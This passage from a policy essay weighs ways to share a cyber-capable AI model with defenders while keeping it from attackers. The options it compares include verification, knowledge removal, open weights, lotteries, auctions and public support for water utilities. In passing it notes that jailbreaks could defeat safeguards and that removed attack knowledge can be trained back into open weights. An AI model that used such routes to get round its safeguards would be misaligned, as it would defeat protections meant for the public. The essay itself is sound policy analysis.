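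Publishing guides costs little, and anyone can read them without being selected. Attackers can read them too, but much of the advice concerns things that only a system's owner has, such as its tests, its internal documents and the right to change its code.

Published methods for finding flaws help most when the reader also has verified access or an open-weight model, because they are of little use with a model that refuses to look for flaws. Companies also tend to publish their methods late and leave out whatever they think gives them an edge. A developer could limit the delay by requiring partners with early access to publish general lessons within, say, 60 days. Partners might write something vague to satisfy the rule, but Cloudflare published a useful account in six weeks without being required to.

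### Removing dangerous knowledge

Another approach is to build a model without the dangerous skill, so that anyone can be given access to the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

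That alone did not make the model safe to publish. AISI later found that it matched Mythos 5 on three attack simulations. Skill at hacking seems to come largely from skill at programming, as it did in Mythos Preview. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the removed material back in, and to the extent the removal works, it also makes the model less useful to defenders. The method may suit biology better, where a dangerous project can depend on particular facts that a model can't easily infer.

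### Open weights at once, or nothing for anyone

If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, every defender with enough computing power could have started using it the same day. ENISA wouldn't have waited until September for a Mythos model, no American order could have switched it off, and no firm would have gained a head start in practising with it.

Attackers would have started that day too, and they would probably have finished sooner, because they need only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and get customers to install it. Banks and utilities can take months to install an update, and during that time anyone with the weights could have attacked them with the best tool available.

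The closest thing to a test of this is the release of GLM-5.3, which nobody had publicly linked to a serious attack in its first five weeks. But by then the makers of much of the world's most important software had spent five months repairing their code with Mythos Preview, so selective release may be part of the reason.

Anthropic could instead have kept the model from everyone until it had good safeguards. That would have denied the model to attackers for a while, but also to defenders. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff would have kept practising and its competitors would have kept building. A general delay makes most sense when a developer can't trust partners to protect a model from theft, or when people can use the time for work that doesn't need the model, such as replacing old equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon compare an idle delay with China's policy on Covid-19. Lockdowns kept the virus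 out for about two years, but the vaccines were less potent than Western ones and many elderly people didn't take them. When the restrictions ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed.

### Responsible Advanced Access

None of the options so far, apart from open weights and published methods, takes the power to choose away from the developer. The four Comcast employees who wrote Aspen Digital's paper want a public framework to govern it. They call their proposal Responsible Advanced Access and list five questions that any such framework should answer:

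- Who is eligible? They suggest organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is especially likely to produce useful findings.
- What must participants do? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with their peers.
- How does access widen? It should happen in phases, so that repairs can begin before more people get the model.
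- Who convenes the process? An existing body could do it, such as a government agency responsible for a sector or a joint council of industry and government.
- Who defines the rules? Participants should know in advance what counts as misuse, who enforces the terms and what the penalties are.

The proposal needs no new licensing law. The paper's main factual claim is that no single company can see which technologies matter in every sector, so a developer choosing alone will leave gaps. That claim holds up. In May, makers of operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery such as pumps and switches, were annoyed at being left out, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Anthropic later made that technology a priority.

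The paper's eligibility standard is less helpful, because every large bank, hospital group and telephone company could meet it and the paper offers no way to rank them. The authors also have an interest beyond getting Comcast admitted. The conveners they suggest include a federal advisory committee on telecommunications security and the councils through which industries deal with government. One author has led a working group of the advisory committee, and two have co-chaired committees of the communications industry's council. Their knowledge of these bodies is a reason to listen to them, but a small competitor of Comcast might not regard the arrangement as neutral.

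Infrastructure operators would also bear the cost of repairing flaws sooner than they had planned, and developers would bear the cost of supervising more users. The paper treats this work as a public service that governments may need to support with legal protection and sometimes money.

### A neutral allocator, appeals and end dates

An independent body, like the one Anthropic suggested in April, could allocate access to several developers' models. A small organisation could then fill in one application instead of three or four. The body would have no scanner or coding tool to sell, so a company it refused would have less reason to suspect a commercial motive.

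It would also know less about each model than the people who built it, and it might take months to decide, when the whole head start lasts five to eight months. Separate programmes also give applicants more than one chance. The security researcher whom OpenAI's programme turned away had a place in Anthropic's, whereas a mistake by a single allocator would shut an applicant out of both. Developers could sensibly set the security requirements and leave the outside body to rank the applicants who meet them. If that body were a government agency, it would apply the government's priorities, the first of which in June was nationality.

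Adding an appeals process would be a smaller change. An applicant that Anthropic refuses can currently only apply again. A proper appeal would need a reason for the refusal, a reviewer who had no part in it and a deadline. Developers may worry that detailed reasons would teach criminals how to get through. To avoid this, the reviewer could read the whole file while the applicant learns only which requirement it missed. Appeals would catch software faults and careless decisions, but they wouldn't help a company that the criteria themselves exclude. A legal ban on unreasonable discrimination would do more for such a company.

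A fixed end date for restricted access limits how long insiders stay ahead. The developer might announce at launch that anyone who meets the same security requirements can have the model after 90 days. Excluded firms could then plan around the date. CERT/CC's old 45-day rule similarly used a deadline to put pressure on software makers that were slow to repair flaws.

However, a fixed date can force a developer to release a model before it is safe. If Anthropic had promised in April to put Mythos Preview on general sale after 90 days, it would have had to do so in early July, whether or not its safeguards were ready. It is safer to promise vetted access on a fixed date and leave the date of general sale open. A developer could also tie access to an event instead of a date. If Anthropic had promised to open applications once anyone could download a comparable model, it would arguably have had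 to do so when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, about five weeks before it actually did. But this kind of trigger is open to dispute, since analysts still disagree about whether the two models were comparable.

### Lotteries and auctions

A developer could draw lots when more organisations qualify than it has the chips to serve. Lobbying wouldn't improve an applicant's odds, and a lottery run by an outsider would be hard to rig. A lottery would also produce better evidence about early access. Mosk's study of disclosures couldn't fully separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the existing strengths of the companies Anthropic picked. The winners and losers of a lottery differ only by chance, so researchers could compare them directly. Economists did this after Oregon drew names in 2008 for places in its public health insurance programme.

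But a lottery might pass over the maker of an operating system and admit a firm whose software hardly anyone uses. A developer could avoid the worst omissions by admitting the few most important applicants first and choosing among the rest by lottery.

An auction would raise money for more chips and quickly settle who gets access. But a bid reflects the bidder's wealth and private gain. When a water utility repairs its systems, most of the benefit goes to the people who drink the water, and they don't bid.

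Firms would also bid to keep access from their competitors. In the earlier example of two firms, exclusive access raises a firm's profit by 384, but the firm would bid up to 528 because it would lose 144 if its competitor won. That extra 144 reflects no benefit to anyone else. Governments that auction radio frequencies sometimes give small firms a discount. A developer auctioning access could do the same, but no plausible discount would be large enough for a small town to outbid a bank.

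### Public help for weaker defenders

Early access does little for an organisation that can't use it. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to support weaker defenders on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. They don't expect the market to provide this support, because hospitals, utilities and ports are a small and fragmented group of customers, and AI developers know little about how these organisations work.

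The first task is triage, or deciding whom to help first. A government can choose by reach, improving the tools of cloud companies and security providers that already serve many customers, or by consequences, starting with the organisations whose failure would do the most damage. Ee and Kraprayoon would put energy, water, transport and communications first among civilian sectors, and would consider how long each takes to recover. A well-protected grid may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant can take days. They would also prioritise products that many sectors share, such as the security and networking devices at the edge of an organisation's network. The four vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in such devices.

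Next comes translation, which means turning a model into a tool that works in a particular place. A national laboratory can build a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a plant's controls, so that nobody has to test the tool on live pumps. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes an early step at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. The American health research agency ARPA-H is putting more than $40 million into tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Governments can also give companies a reason to develop such tools by promising to buy those that meet a set standard.

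For the last task, distribution, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work inside utilities and hospitals until the tools run properly, perhaps through a national service programme. They would extend this help to allied countries. They think banks and pension funds might contribute because they would lose heavily if shared software or basic services failed.

Some of this began in the second half of 2026. At the end of August the White House launched a pilot for water systems in Texas and was preparing similar efforts for other sectors, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The state's cyber command promises participating utilities security assessments and hands-on help with repairs (TXCC, *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot to defend the water*). In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise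 models, training and technical support for water utilities and similar defenders, according to Security Arsenal's *OpenAI Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A month later Anthropic (2026) announced a programme to provide the people who protect power, water and transport systems with models, on-site engineers and threat research. The company acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

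The United States has 156,000 public water systems, and more than 97% of them serve fewer than 10,000 customers, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. That is over 151,000 small systems, many with hardly any IT staff. The institute's own training pilot aimed to reach up to 200 utilities in two years. If one visiting engineer could help 25 small utilities a year, reaching all of them would take about 6,000 engineer-years and cost $1.2 billion at $200,000 per engineer-year. A rich country can afford that, but it would struggle to find 6,000 spare security engineers.

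### A water utility, a start-up and a bank

Three hypothetical organisations want the same flaw-finding model. The first is a water utility that serves 8,000 people, has one IT employee and runs its pumps with software bought from a supplier. The second is a security start-up with 12 employees and enough money for 18 months, which hopes to sell a testing product built on the model. The third is a bank with hundreds of security engineers and tens of millions of lines of its own code.

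The utility could probably get Defense Access, but it has almost no code of its own to scan and can't fix its supplier's code. Claude Security is nearly useless to it for the same reason. Open weights would leave it worse off, because attackers could use them immediately and the utility could not. It would gain most, without needing the model itself, if the supplier got early access and fixed the pump software, and an engineer then visited to install the update, change the default passwords and disconnect whatever didn't need to be online.

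The start-up needs the model more than either of the others, but most of the restricted options suit it badly. Fable blocks penetration testing. The company may qualify for Red Team Access, but Anthropic's rules would stop it from selling a product that customers can prompt freely. Claude Security may compete with whatever the company builds. Open weights would suit it best. A fixed end date would be second best, because without one the company can't tell its investors whether the wait will be two months or ten.

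Almost every option works for the bank. It can pass identity checks, afford an Enterprise plan, run open weights on its own machines and win an auction. It also has enough code and staff to gain practice quickly. A general delay would be its worst outcome, though it could still use the models already on sale. An allocator that considers only the damage an attack could do would probably put the bank near the top of the list, but one that considers how much difference access makes might not.

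A lottery could give a scarce place to the utility, which can barely use it, and leave the start-up without one, even though giving all three the same chance seems fair. Any allocator should therefore ask what an applicant needs before deciding whether to give it the model.

### Which options work together

The table applies the four questions to each option. The rows on allocators, appeals, end dates, lotteries and auctions assume that every user still has to pass a security check.

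| Option | Keeps it from attackers? | Defenders who can use it | Spreads practice? | Who chooses? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing, spring 2026 | Mostly | About 200 organisations | A lot, to a few | Developer |
| General release with safeguards | Mostly, unless someone finds a serious jailbreak | Everyone, but not for most security work | Little in security | Developer, by task |
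| Broad verification | Fairly well; criminals may steal accounts | Potentially hundreds of thousands | Yes | Developer, by published rules |
| Scanning service | Fairly well; a list of flaws can help attackers | Thousands already | Repair, but not directing the model | Developer |
| Published methods | No effect on the model itself | Anyone with a suitable model | The part that carries over | Nobody |
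| Removing knowledge | Only slightly, on Moonshot's figures | Everyone, with a weaker tool | Yes | Developer, during training |
| Immediate open weights | No | Everyone with the hardware | Yes, and all start together | Nobody |
| Delay for everyone | Until a competitor catches up | None | Only to the developer's staff | Developer |
| Neutral or public allocator | As well as its checks do | As many as there are places | To those it ranks highest | Public or independent body |
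| Appeals | As well as before | Slightly more | Slightly more widely | Developer, with outside review |
| Fixed end date | Less well as numbers grow | Many, after the date | Sooner | Developer at first, then a rule |
| Lottery | As well as its checks do | As many as there are places | To a random mix | Chance |
| Auction | As well as its checks do | As many as there are places | To the richest | The highest bidders |
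| Public help | Yes, if users get tools and not the model | As many as engineers can visit | Yes, if engineers also train staff | Government |

Safeguards and verification depend on each other. Safeguards keep dangerous functions from people nobody has checked, and verification restores those functions to defenders who can't work without them. A scanning service goes well with public engineers, because a small organisation that writes some software can easily end up with more reported flaws than it can fix. Removing attack material works poorly with open-weight models, because people can put the material back. Auctions and exclusive access also combine poorly, because the highest bid may come from the firm most afraid of its competitor.

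Selective release also improves when a developer sets limits on it in advance. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have limited access for the first 60 days to the makers of the most widely used software and required them to publish their general methods by the end of that period. In early June it could then have opened applications to verified users, with appeals to an outside reviewer, while the public got only the safeguarded version. Insiders would have led other vetted defenders by two months instead of six. On the learning curve used earlier, after a newcomer's first month, an insider's cost per finding is 70% of the newcomer's with a two-month lead and 53% with a six-month lead. This plan would have required a large vetting staff by June, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews were still running late after it opened applications in October.
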